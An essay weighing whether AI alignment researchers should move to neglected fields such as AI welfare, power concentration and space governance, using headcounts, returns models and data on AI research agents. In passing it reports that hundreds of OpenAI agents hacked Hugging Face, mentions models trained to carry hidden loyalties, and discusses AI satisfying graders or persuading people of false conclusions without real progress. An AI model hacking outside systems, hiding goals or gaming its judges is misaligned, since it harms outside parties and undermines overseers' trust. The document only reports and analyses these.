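In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (April 2025, updated December 2025), Rose Hadshar said she knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who were trying to stop AI from putting extreme power in very few hands, and even fewer who did so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public grant round, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. If each worker costs $200,000 a year, $4 million would pay for 20 people for a year.

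80,000 Hours ranks the risk of a small group using AI to seize power among the most pressing problems, but advises most people to bear it in mind for now rather than work on it directly. There are few jobs, and nobody knows what works because so few people have tried anything. Careless work could also do harm. Publicising how a small group might seize power could give ambitious people ideas, and stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. 80,000 Hours thinks someone well placed to work on the problem should probably do so, but it is much less encouraging to people without good judgement on the subject or colleagues who could correct them.

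A LessWrong post that is also called *Extreme power concentration* attributes most of the work to three organisations, one of which its author is promoting. Another is Forethought, where MacAskill works and where, according to Stone, most newcomers to longtermist space governance go for advice. The same person may therefore appear in more than one of these headcounts. The people who made the counts know their fields best, but they also tend to want more people working in them.

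Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered contracts, seed funding, introductions and visits to the group's Oxford office. It invited people to apply even if they lacked the right expertise or had no concrete idea of what to do. This helps people who can create their own jobs. It also suggests that the field lacked people with workable plans, since a funder with many good proposals would have less reason to invite applicants who had none.

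The count of a few dozen leaves out some alignment researchers whose work also reduces the risk of concentrated power. A company or official might train an AI system to secretly serve them while appearing to work for everyone. Researchers who audit models for hidden goals could find one whether a person planted it or the model developed it by itself. An alignment researcher who cares about the concentration of power might do more by taking up such audits than by changing fields.

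### People whom the counts leave out

AI ethicists and others outside effective altruism complain that the movement calls a problem neglected when its members have only just noticed it. The complaint has some force, since 80,000 Hours itself says that lots of people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work on the concentration of power in general, and that many academic fields study questions related to AI welfare.

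How much existing work in other fields matters to a newcomer depends on what she would do. If she wants to limit the market power of AI companies, competition lawyers have done similar work for decades, and she would be joining a large field in which she has little experience. If she wants to test whether a military AI system would obey an illegal order from a president, few of those lawyers could do the work. But they may know which courts and agencies could act on her results, so she would waste time if she ignored them because they don't use the term "AI-enabled coup".

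One could therefore list the specific tasks a newcomer might take on and ask who would do each one if she didn't, including people who would do it for other reasons. A neuroscientist may develop a better test of consciousness to help patients who can't speak, and a government may protect its satellites because its army needs them. This takes longer than counting the members of a movement, but it gives a much better idea of how much work would go undone.

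### What a small headcount can mean

*Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* argues that AI welfare deserves investigation because the number of future AI minds could be enormous and very few people work on the problem seriously. That is a good reason to look into the problem but a weaker reason to leave another job for it, because a field can be small for reasons that would also stop a newcomer from achieving much.

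The hopeful explanation is that hardly anyone has looked, so the best opportunities are still open. Long argues that a driven researcher can advance AI welfare remarkably quickly because the field is so small. He knows the field well, but he also leads an organisation that needs recruits. His claim would be more convincing if recent entrants who weren't founders had produced work that others use. For example, if one of them had studied models' reports about themselves and found something that changed how a company tests its models, the next person to join would have reason to be optimistic.

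A field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress. Larger neighbouring fields provide some of the best evidence of this. Philosophers have argued about consciousness for decades without agreeing on a theory, so a lack of people can't be the main obstacle, and ten more are unlikely to settle the question. Those ten might make much more progress on a question that few philosophers have studied, such as whether a model's preferences stay the same when researchers reword their questions. Researchers could also write down what they expect to learn in the next two years. If they repeatedly failed to learn it despite having enough time and money, that would be evidence that the problem is intractable for now.

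Or there may be plenty of useful work but nobody to pay for it or supervise it. The number of vacancies alone can't show this, because a field with no money and a field with no capable applicants may both advertise very few posts. It would help to know whether employers turned away capable applicants. If Eleos rejected dozens of people who could have done the research scientist's job well, the field needs more money or managers before it needs more applicants. If Eleos couldn't find even one, a suitable alignment researcher who switched to AI welfare would be very valuable.

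Funders have similar evidence. A funder that runs out of money before it runs out of good proposals needs another donor more than another applicant, while one with money left over needs people who can design and lead their own projects. Longview has held two rounds of grants for AI welfare. It could answer much of this by publishing how many proposals it received, how many more it would have funded with a larger budget, and how many of its first fellows found a paid job in the field when their grants ended.

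## What changes when companies, governments and universities move into AI safety?

The case for leaving alignment depends on how many people already work on it and how few work on the alternatives. Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (two half-time workers count as one), with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as governance and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he estimated a total of about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

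He listed every organisation he could find and guessed how many people at each worked on safety, based on its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. His figures for technical researchers add up to 90 at four large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), about 130 in university groups and 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. More than half of the technical researchers worked elsewhere, mostly at non-profits and small companies.

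Some readers thought McAleese's figures were too low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40people, not the 30 McAleese had counted, and McAleese accepted that companies may have many staff who work on safety part of the time. Another noticed that his estimate of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 in his earlier count to more than 100. This reader suggested that if McAleese keeps discovering groups that have existed for years, the true technical figure for 2025 could be 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the change came from his new method, which assumes that each organisation has always been as large as it is today. This overstates the figures for early years but doesn't affect the latest one.

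The case for moving from alignment to AI welfare would be stronger if technical safety researchers have been undercounted. If there were 1,200 of them instead of 600, the value of AI welfare work relative to alignment work in the earlier example would rise from 2.4 to 4.8 under logarithmic returns, and from 0.6 to 0.9 under square-root returns. But a count of AI welfare researchers could miss people in the same way, and if both counts are half the true number, the ratios stay at 2.4 and 0.6.

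The two totals probably make growth look faster than it was. A rise from 100 to 500 people in non-technical work over three years would mean growth of 71 percent a year, but the trend McAleese fitted to that part of the field grows by about 30 percent a year. He probably missed many of these people in his 2022 count. His trend for technical researchers grows by 21 percent a year. If both rates held for another year, the field had about 730 technical researchers and 650 others in 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

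### Who pays for the growth

Some non-profits now pay well, as do the employers where MacAskill put starting pay at around $1 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she could raise the money for a team many times larger but couldn't find the people. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, compared with McAleese's figure of 31 a year earlier.

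Governments have begun to fund outside research as well as their own institutes. Canada and Germany gave C$300 million to LawZero, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, and McAleese counted ten people there that year. If a researcher costs C$300,000 a year, half of the new money would pay for 100 people for five years, leaving the other half for computing.

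Evidence on universities is thinner. McAleese found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. But researchers choose their own labels, and a label doesn't show how much they publish or whether their work helps to prevent a catastrophe. Universities also lose people to the companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as professors and students leave, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. When a company hires a professor to work on safety, it may gain a researcher, but the field may lose the people she would have trained.

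### How arrivals change the calculation

In the earlier invented example, people put 10,000 units of work a year into alignment. An effective altruist produced 10 units and an outsider produced 6. If newcomers double the total to 20,000, the next unit is worth half as much under logarithmic returns. If there are also spare applicants, an outsider can replace an effective altruist who leaves, so alignment loses 4 units instead of 10.

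| | 10,000 units of existing work | 20,000 units of existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Added by one more effective altruist | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Lost if she leaves and nobody replaces her | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Lost if she leaves and an outsider replaces her | 0.002 | 0.001 |

If she leaves alignment now, the field loses a fifth of what it would have lost when it was smaller and nobody could replace her. She would add 0.04 in AI welfare in both cases, so the gain from moving rises from eight times the loss to 40 times.

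This assumes that workers arrive faster than jobs do, but a new employer can add jobs without adding workers. If a government institute opens 50 posts and fills them with researchers from non-profits, the field has no more researchers than before and the non-profits have 50 vacancies. People in AI safety often move between employers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes their careers before OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped to start Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI models.

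METR's difficulty in hiring suggests that funding for its kind of work has grown faster than the number of people available to do it. So a researcher at a large company with many applicants may be easy to replace, while one at METR may be harder to replace than before the companies started hiring.

Newcomers can also make other people's work more valuable. Suppose the value of AI policy work is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of advocates, so that neither group achieves anything without the other. With 300 researchers and 100 advocates, one more advocate adds 0.87 and one more researcher adds 0.29. If another 300 researchers arrive, one more advocate adds 1.22 and one more researcher adds only 0.20. The newcomers therefore raise the value of an extra advocate from three times that of an extra researcher to six times. A policy researcher in this example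 might do best to become an advocate, even if she is rather worse at advocacy than at research.

### What newcomers have little reason to fund

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an AI policy group, estimated from LinkedIn data that there were three researchers for every advocate. Michael Dickens cites this estimate in his 2025 review of AI safety for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He concluded that policy advocacy, or getting officials to adopt safety rules, was more neglected than research into what the rules should be. For example, he found very few people turning that research into draft laws, although legislators often sponsor bills that outsiders have written.

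Dickens also thought policy work received much less money than technical research, and kept that view in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), though he had not seriously tried to measure the difference. He spent three months on the review and had no background in policy, so his ranking is an informed guess. AI companies spend money on policy too, but he judged that most of it was used to oppose safety regulation.

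This is roughly what you would expect given their interests. A company has good reason to pay for research that stops its models from embarrassing it or harming its customers. It has much less reason to pay someone to publicise its failures or campaign for a law that would delay its next model. Government institutes can't easily campaign against their own ministers, and universities promote people more for publishing papers than for drafting bills.

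Donors could fill the gap, but they also have reasons to prefer research. *stop donating to ai safety research* argues that they should give to political advocacy, even though American donors can't deduct these gifts from their taxes. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, says Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in AI safety, has never directly funded advocacy for a pause in AI development. He expects funders to lean further towards cooperation with the companies as money arrives from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Young researchers who hope to work at these companies also have a reason to avoid criticizing them publicly.

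Advocacy had become less neglected by late 2026. Public attention to AI risk surged in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that one new group announced $4 million of spending on the American midterm elections. Another, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to support a candidate who had long worked on AI safety. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation and started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations in the third quarter.

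Some people inside the companies now want slower development too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, the sceptic rahulxyz (2026) replied that the companies had kept releasing stronger models while their leaders called for restraint.

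A company might call for a slowdown while still releasing new models if it would rather slow down only when its rivals do. A law that binds everyone hurts a company less than slowing down alone, because its rivals can't overtake it, so the company may sincerely support one. But it still has little reason to fund people who say that it should stop first, or that its safety record is poor. That work is probably more neglected now than advocacy in general.

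More campaigning may also create more opposition. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI, and describes a counter-campaign promoted by industry insiders and political groups. Dickens thought advocacy could backfire but was worth the risk, partly because his own research had found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support.

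Even where advocacy is neglected, an alignment researcher may be the wrong person to do it. Dickens cites a 2009 book on American lobbying that found that one of the best predictors of success was how many former officials a side employed as lobbyists. He adds that campaigners can hire lobbyists for any cause, and law firms that specialise in drafting bills. These professionals may therefore have the comparative advantage in much of this work, which may need donors more than researchers. An alignment researcher is harder to replace when the task is to explain to a legislator what a company's safety tests can and can't detect.

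### Whether to leave the companies

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most capable models. He argued that their work wasn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, because safety sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He hoped that some of them would join LawZero or groups like it, so he was also recruiting. People who followed his advice could still work on alignment.

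In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move from Anthropic to METR. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and doubts that governments will restrain them while nobody outside can see what they are building. He wants to show that independent checks are possible.

Benton also says his former colleagues stay mainly because less conscientious people would replace them. This complicates the usual estimate of replaceability. Suppose a replacement does 90 percent as much research but never objects to an unsafe release. If the original researcher's objections would sometimes have succeeded, her departure could do far more harm than the loss of 10 percent of her research.

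Staff objections have had some success. According to Hashim and Irwin, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from employees. But a political donation is easier to give up than a new model. Korbak and his colleagues say that their dismissals, and the way OpenAI handled them, have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. This is only their side of the story. If they are right, the case for staying at OpenAI has weakened, though this may not be true at other companies.

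People outside the companies also depend on people inside. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR investigated, with Korbak as its technical contact at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. That access would be much harder to arrange, and the results harder to interpret, if every sympathetic employee had left.

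Inside and outside work are therefore complementary. If METR can't find enough suitable people, the first few researchers who leave a company for it may do a lot of good. As more follow, METR's shortage eases and the companies have fewer people to cooperate with it or object from within. Bengio's advice may be right for many of the people he addressed, but not all of them.

### When newcomers don't replace those who leave

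Leaving a field when others arrive makes sense only if the newcomers do the work the leaver would have done and keep doing it. McAleese lists 122 people at organisations he classes under interpretability, but only eight in active groups in agent foundations, which is mathematical theory about systems that pursue goals. The growth of AI safety therefore did little to replace an agent foundations researcher who left. But he also marks the ten-person technical group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a pioneer of that work, as closed in 2024, and now lists the institute under advocacy. Agent foundations may be small partly because people who knew it well decided their time was better spent elsewhere.

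Newcomers may also leave the field. McAleese lists Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an alignment group at New York University as closed in 2024. The American government has dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A researcher who moves to space governance because a government has started funding alignment may find three years later that the funding has ended and her knowledge of AI models is out of date. She can allow for this by asking how long the new posts are funded and keeping up with alignment research until she knows somebody else is doing the work.

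The amount of work that needs doing may grow faster than the number of people doing it. With logarithmic returns, if alignment became twice as important while the effort on it doubled, another unit of effort would be worth as much as before. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, against 21 percent for technical safety. At 35 percent, the capabilities workforce would grow to 4.5 times its size in five years, while the safety workforce would grow to 2.6 times. The need for safety research may not grow as quickly as the capabilities workforce, since one good method could make many models safer. But Barnes says METR already has far more work than its staff can do.

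A researcher who decides that her corner of alignment is crowded can look for a less crowded one before she changes fields. Suppose that of the 600 people in technical safety, 500 work on one half of the alignment problem and 100 on the other, while 40 people work on AI welfare. If all three areas received equal effort, a unit of work on either half of alignment would do 2.5 times as much good as a unit of work on AI welfare. As before, she would produce 10 units in alignment or 8 in AI welfare. The table shows how much good she would do in each area, compared with the crowded half of alignment.

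| | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded half of alignment | 1 | 1 |
| Neglected half of alignment | 5 | 2.2 |
| AI welfare | 4 | 1.1 |

She should leave the crowded half of alignment under either assumption, but moving to the neglected half is better than moving to AI welfare. It would also let her use more of her existing knowledge and perhaps keep her mentor, which the table leaves out. This assumes the neglected half is as important and tractable as the crowded one. If it were only half as important, AI welfare would be better under logarithmic returns and about equally good under square-root returns.

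Dickens preferred advocating slower AI development, a neglected part of AI safety, to working in a new field such as AI welfare. He thought AI welfare and similar problems were arguably about as important as alignment and much more neglected. But he saw little hope of solving them before AI transforms society, and little need to start now if advanced AI could help later. Slower development would leave more time for all of these problems. He was quite uncertain about this choice and said it deserved much more attention than he had given it.

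## What changes when AI systems do part of the research?

Dickens was willing to wait for AI's help with problems like AI welfare, but AI systems already do part of the research at AI companies. They too are newcomers to the field, and their abilities are much more uneven than a person's. Someone who can write a program can usually tell whether it was worth writing, but an AI system may be excellent at writing programs and poor at judging which ones are worth writing.

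### How much agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finish the work its researchers give them. In October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

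OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now trust agents with harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid the tasks agents fail at.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human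 times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A model that can do half of all 27-hour tasks should manage more than 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks METR's tasks are too tidy. For the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, he found that estimates based on METR's work were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own data implied. METR (2026) had itself pointed out in January that its tasks were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. OpenAI's figures are therefore the better guide to what agents can take over today, although some of the tasks at OpenAI may have been impossible for anyone. But someone who needs three years to retrain should pay more attention to how fast agents are improving.

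METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

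### Comparative advantage against a machine

Suppose a researcher can code two experiments or judge one research proposal in a day. A day's computing lets AI agents code 40 experiments or judge four proposals. The agents have the absolute advantage in both tasks, but they give up ten experiments for each proposal they judge, while she gives up two. If one proposal has to be judged, she should judge it. Together they can then code 40 experiments, compared with 32 if the agents judge the proposal and she writes code.

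People's comparative advantage is therefore in the work where AI's lead over them is smallest, or where AI is furthest behind them, even if they are better at other work.

In Ricardo's example, Portugal had a fixed number of workers, but anyone with enough money can run more AI agents. If computing costs $2,000 a day and the agents judge four proposals a day, each judgement costs $500. An employer who can buy the computing then has no reason to pay a person more than $500 for the same judgement. If the price of computing halves, that limit falls to $250. The person will always have a comparative advantage in something, but that work may not pay much.

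MacAskill expects organisations to buy more and more of the research with money. Once AI can do a job, an organisation can have as much of that work as it can pay for, without running a hiring round or losing quality as it expands. Talent gaps in such jobs would then become funding gaps. He thinks the harder problem will be knowing how to use this labour and money well.

For now, using AI systems for research favours rich employers. EconoTimes reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents' work a day at list prices. Longview's largest grant for AI welfare researchers, $150,000 a year, would cover about 62 days of that use and leave nothing for living expenses. Donors who want AI labour to help the neglected fields would have to pay for computing as well as salaries.

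### Does AI make alignment researchers easier to spare?

Adding workers to alignment makes each one less valuable, but adding AI agents may not if they help people instead of replacing them. In the earlier invented example, an effective altruist added 10 units to a total of 10,000, which was worth 0.005 under logarithmic returns. If agents double everyone's output in alignment, she adds 20 units to a total of 20,000, which is still worth 0.005. If agents instead produce another 10,000 units by themselves, she adds 10 units to 20,000, and her contribution is worth half as much. The table compares the value of her contribution with what it would be without agents.

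| | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Agents double each person's output | 1 | 1.4 |
| Agents do as much as all the people, by themselves | 0.5 | 0.7 |

So if agents mainly make people more productive, they give her no reason to leave alignment, and under square-root returns they give her a reason to stay. At present they seem to make some people more productive and replace others. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes projects in which agents updated scientists' old programs, and much of the human work shifted from writing code to verifying the results. This makes people with the experience to verify results more productive. Agents may instead replace juniors, since MATS Research found that automation was raising the standard juniors have to meet.

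OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. That implies six people with agents are worth at least ten without them. But the question was hypothetical, and it covered AI research in general rather than alignment.

Agents also help make AI more capable, which increases the need for alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Work on capabilities often has a quick measure of success, such as a benchmark score, while alignment researchers may not know whether a method would work on a more capable model. If this difference leads agents to speed up capabilities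 more than alignment, people who can do the parts of alignment that agents can't will become more valuable.

### Problems whose answers are hard to check

Companies improve their AI models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to the moral status of AI systems or the design of institutions, where success is hard to define or takes years to show. AI may therefore remain relatively weak on such problems, which would give people a comparative advantage there.

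METR's results on test design and philosophical arguments fit this, and so does *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which found that the best agents performed poorly on open-ended research. But designing tests and choosing research directions are also part of alignment, and AI welfare includes work that is easy to check, such as testing whether a model's preferences are stable. The evidence favours moving to certain tasks within each field more than moving between fields.

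Philosophical arguments are closer to the question of moral status, but that result is hard to interpret because, if METR compared the models' scores with people's judgements, a model that disagreed because it was right would have lost marks. Progress on test design over the past year also suggests that such weaknesses may not last long enough to plan a career around.

People also find these problems hard to check. Dai credits much of his self-doubt to his early work in cryptography, where somebody would soon find a clear flaw in a scheme he had thought secure. Philosophers of consciousness rarely get such corrections. If people make almost no progress on a question and AI makes even less, people have the advantage, but working on it still does little good. Dai has also suggested that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

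### The case for waiting

Suppose ten people could answer a question about AI welfare in five years, but after three years AI systems appear that could answer it in a month. By then the ten people have done three-fifths of the work. If the AI systems can build on that work, the 30 person-years save the systems about 18 days. The ten people would have done better to spend the three years on something AI couldn't soon do, or on making sure the AI systems were trustworthy.

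This argument is stronger if AI improves quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If so, much philosophical work that starts today would be unfinished when better help arrived.

If AI can soon do philosophy well, it can probably do a lot of alignment research too, so being able to leave philosophy for AI to do later isn't a general reason to work on alignment instead. But people can't wait for AI to do the alignment work they need before they can trust it with the rest.

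The calculation also assumes that someone asks the AI systems the question and acts on the answer. If it would otherwise take another year for anyone to think of asking, preparing people to ask could bring the answer forward by a year instead of 18 days. If a legislature has to decide after two years, it will have only the ten people's partial answer.

### Would anyone listen, and should they?

MacAskill made a similar case to Dai in the comments on his 2025 essay. He argued that people could train AI systems on these questions and build tools around them, so that useful work starts months earlier. They could also work to ensure that somebody uses AI on these questions at all, and that the most important decision-makers care about the questions and listen to the results.

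Dai thought this could backfire badly. People can only judge progress on these questions by their own judgement, and it may be easier for an AI system to satisfy that judgement than to make real progress. He compared this with a problem researchers already have when they use one language model to grade another during training. He also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't or shouldn't trust the results.

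A reader suggested to both of them that if AI systems handle today's philosophical questions as well as the best philosophers do, they may be no more likely than people to go wrong on new ones. The reader added that the people who would make the decisions are far from the best philosophers. Dai answered that AI systems might tell different people different things, and wondered what Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy.

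MacAskill is right that good answers achieve nothing if nobody asks for them or acts on them. But a leader who learns to listen to AI before anyone can tell its good answers from its merely persuasive ones may be worse off than one who ignores it. Work on judging the answers should therefore come before work on getting leaders to use them, or at least progress as quickly. Researchers could hide known mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which ones a model finds, or ask it to defend a conclusion that experts know is false and see how many non-experts it persuades. These tests would show whether a model is careless or can persuade people of false conclusions, but they couldn't reveal a mistake that no philosopher has noticed.

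Dai prefers a long pause, but said that without one, good strategic advice from AI would help a lot and might matter even more than AI's philosophical ability. He expected that decision-makers wouldn't think to ask for such advice or trust it by default. To that extent, he and MacAskill agree about what needs preparing.

### What can wait

A task can't wait if it informs a decision that people will make before better AI arrives and would find hard to reverse. Anthropic can rewrite its rule against abusing its models whenever it learns more, and a state legislature can repeal a ban on legal personhood for AI, though less easily. A treaty on space is much harder to change, because countries that benefit from it can refuse to amend it. The table applies this test to four problems.

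| | Better AI could probably do it later | People need to do it now |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | Develop a theory of consciousness, or a full account of AI rights | Advise on laws and company rules that could become precedents |
| Space governance | Work out how to divide other star systems | Influence treaties while governments negotiate them |
| Concentration of power | Design institutions for a society with AGI | Check models for hidden loyalties, and get agreement that AI should obey the law |
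| Alignment | Run routine experiments with checkable results | Find out when people can trust AI's own research |

Some work in the last column can be done without answering the underlying question. Someone who doesn't know how to divide other star systems can still argue for a treaty that expires or comes up for review after ten years. Such a treaty would keep the choice open until people, or AI systems they have good reason to trust, understand it better. This work takes the skills of a lawyer or diplomat more than those of a philosopher.

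Some entries could move between the columns. If governments don't negotiate a new space treaty soon, most of that work can wait too. A theory of consciousness would become urgent if a company were about to create billions of AI systems that it couldn't later change or shut down.

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of how much agents help in different fields. OpenAI measured work by its own researchers, which is a poor guide to research on moral status or treaties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

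A funder could give AI agents to some alignment researchers and some AI welfare researchers for six months, but not to others in each field. Experts who didn't know who had used agents would then judge the results. If agents helped much more in alignment, the funder would still need to know whether they had multiplied the researchers' work or made some of the researchers unnecessary. To find out, it could also give agents to smaller teams and measure how much less they achieved.

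## Who is suited to the neglected problems, and who should stay in alignment?

Someone who is good at working out when people can trust an AI system's research may be bad at negotiating a space treaty. But MacAskill thinks that effective altruists as a group are suited to the neglected problems. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* credits them with moral seriousness, a concern for the truth, scope sensitivity (caring more about a harm the more individuals it affects), and a willingness to change their minds quickly. MacAskill expects AI to change the world so much over the next ten years that most people will be too slow to revise their plans.

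His evidence is his own judgement and that of people he knows. Some of them put the risk of AI takeover much higher than he does but still agree that these problems particularly suit effective altruists. Claire Zabel, who has written about how to recruit people to reduce existential risks, replied that effective altruists are among the people most likely to study these questions rigorously. These opinions are informed, but they come from people in or close to the movement, none of whom compared effective altruists' work on these problems with anyone else's.

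### Better at both

Others have told MacAskill that effective altruists also outperform other people in AI safety, which would make his case harder to prove. Many of the examples of this are private, so he quotes Caleb Parikh's list of thirteen prominent figures and adds Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up a large part of his family's wealth to speak freely.

The list may partly reflect a head start. MacAskill says almost all the early work on alignment came from effective altruists and from rationalists, an overlapping community that tries to reason better. People who enter a field first have more time to become prominent in it, so the list might look much the same even if they were no more able than those who came later.

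If effective altruists are better at both kinds of work, their comparative advantage is in the one where their lead is larger. Suppose an effective altruist produces 12 units of work a year in alignment or 4 in AI welfare, while an outsider produces 4 or 2. The effective altruist is three times as good at alignment and twice as good at AI welfare. With 600 people in alignment and 40 in AI welfare, a unit of AI welfare work was worth 3 units of alignment work under logarithmic returns. If the effective altruist moves, AI welfare gains the equivalent of 12 units of alignment work and alignment loses 12, so there is no net gain. If the outsider moves, AI welfare gains the equivalent of 6 and alignment loses 4. Outsiders should therefore move first, even though effective altruists would do the new job twice as well.

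Nobody has measured either lead, and measuring the one in AI welfare would be hard. Dai has noted that philosophers who have read the same literature can reach very different conclusions, so expert judges might not agree about whose work was better.

There is some reason to expect a larger lead in new fields. MacAskill says the most valuable work in AI safety typically came from people who understood the whole picture and saw something important that almost nobody was doing. His examples are information security and control (research on using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned). This ability should be most useful where nobody has yet decided what the problems are, which is truer of AI welfare than of a branch of alignment with hundreds of researchers and an agreed set of methods.

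But it would be just as useful in the unexplored parts of alignment. One reader of MacAskill's essay thought effective altruists were important to AI safety because they ask which research directions are worth pursuing. This reader complained that the safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still putting a lot of money and effort into interpretability, despite serious doubts about whether it would reduce the risk much. Many people compare problems once, settle on AI safety, then stop comparing. If effective altruists are unusually willing to keep comparing, more applicants for ordinary research jobs wouldn't replace what alignment would lose if they left.

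Effective altruists' advantage probably also varies among the neglected problems. Concern for beings unlike oneself is a plausible advantage in AI welfare. It helps much less in persuading a defence ministry to accept limits on satellites, where contacts and years of experience matter more.

### Doubts about the movement's judgement

The reader who feared that newcomers could send a young field in the wrong direction also pointed out that valuable work in AI safety is done by the sharp, wise people who can work without much feedback. The reader suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative, philosophical topics because they enjoy them, and admitted to the same taste. After trying to correct for it, the reader was less sure that the neglected problems were as important as they had seemed.

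MacAskill's essay gives this suspicion some support. One of his main reasons for taking up these problems is that the movement feels intellectually adrift, and he calls it a fortunate bonus that they raise so many unanswered questions. Having new questions to work on may be good for the movement, but it doesn't make the problems more important. People drawn to AI welfare could ask themselves whether they would still want to work on it if the job were running the same test on a model 500 times or managing a non-profit's payroll.

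Dai objected that effective altruism attracts people who are too certain that one kind of altruism is right, though he made an exception for people like MacAskill who discuss their uncertainty openly. He doesn't call himself an effective altruist, and he is sceptical of the impartial altruism that the philosopher Peter Singer defends, which counts everyone's interests equally. Overconfidence does no harm in many causes and may even help, since someone can distribute malaria nets very well without having the right theory of ethics. But what people owe to AI systems depends heavily on philosophical judgement, so overconfidence there could do a lot of damage.

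Dai offered this as an impression, without data. Many effective altruists have changed their minds about which cause matters most, but this is only weak evidence against him, because a person can switch from working on malaria to working on AI while remaining completely certain about the ethical theory that led her to both.

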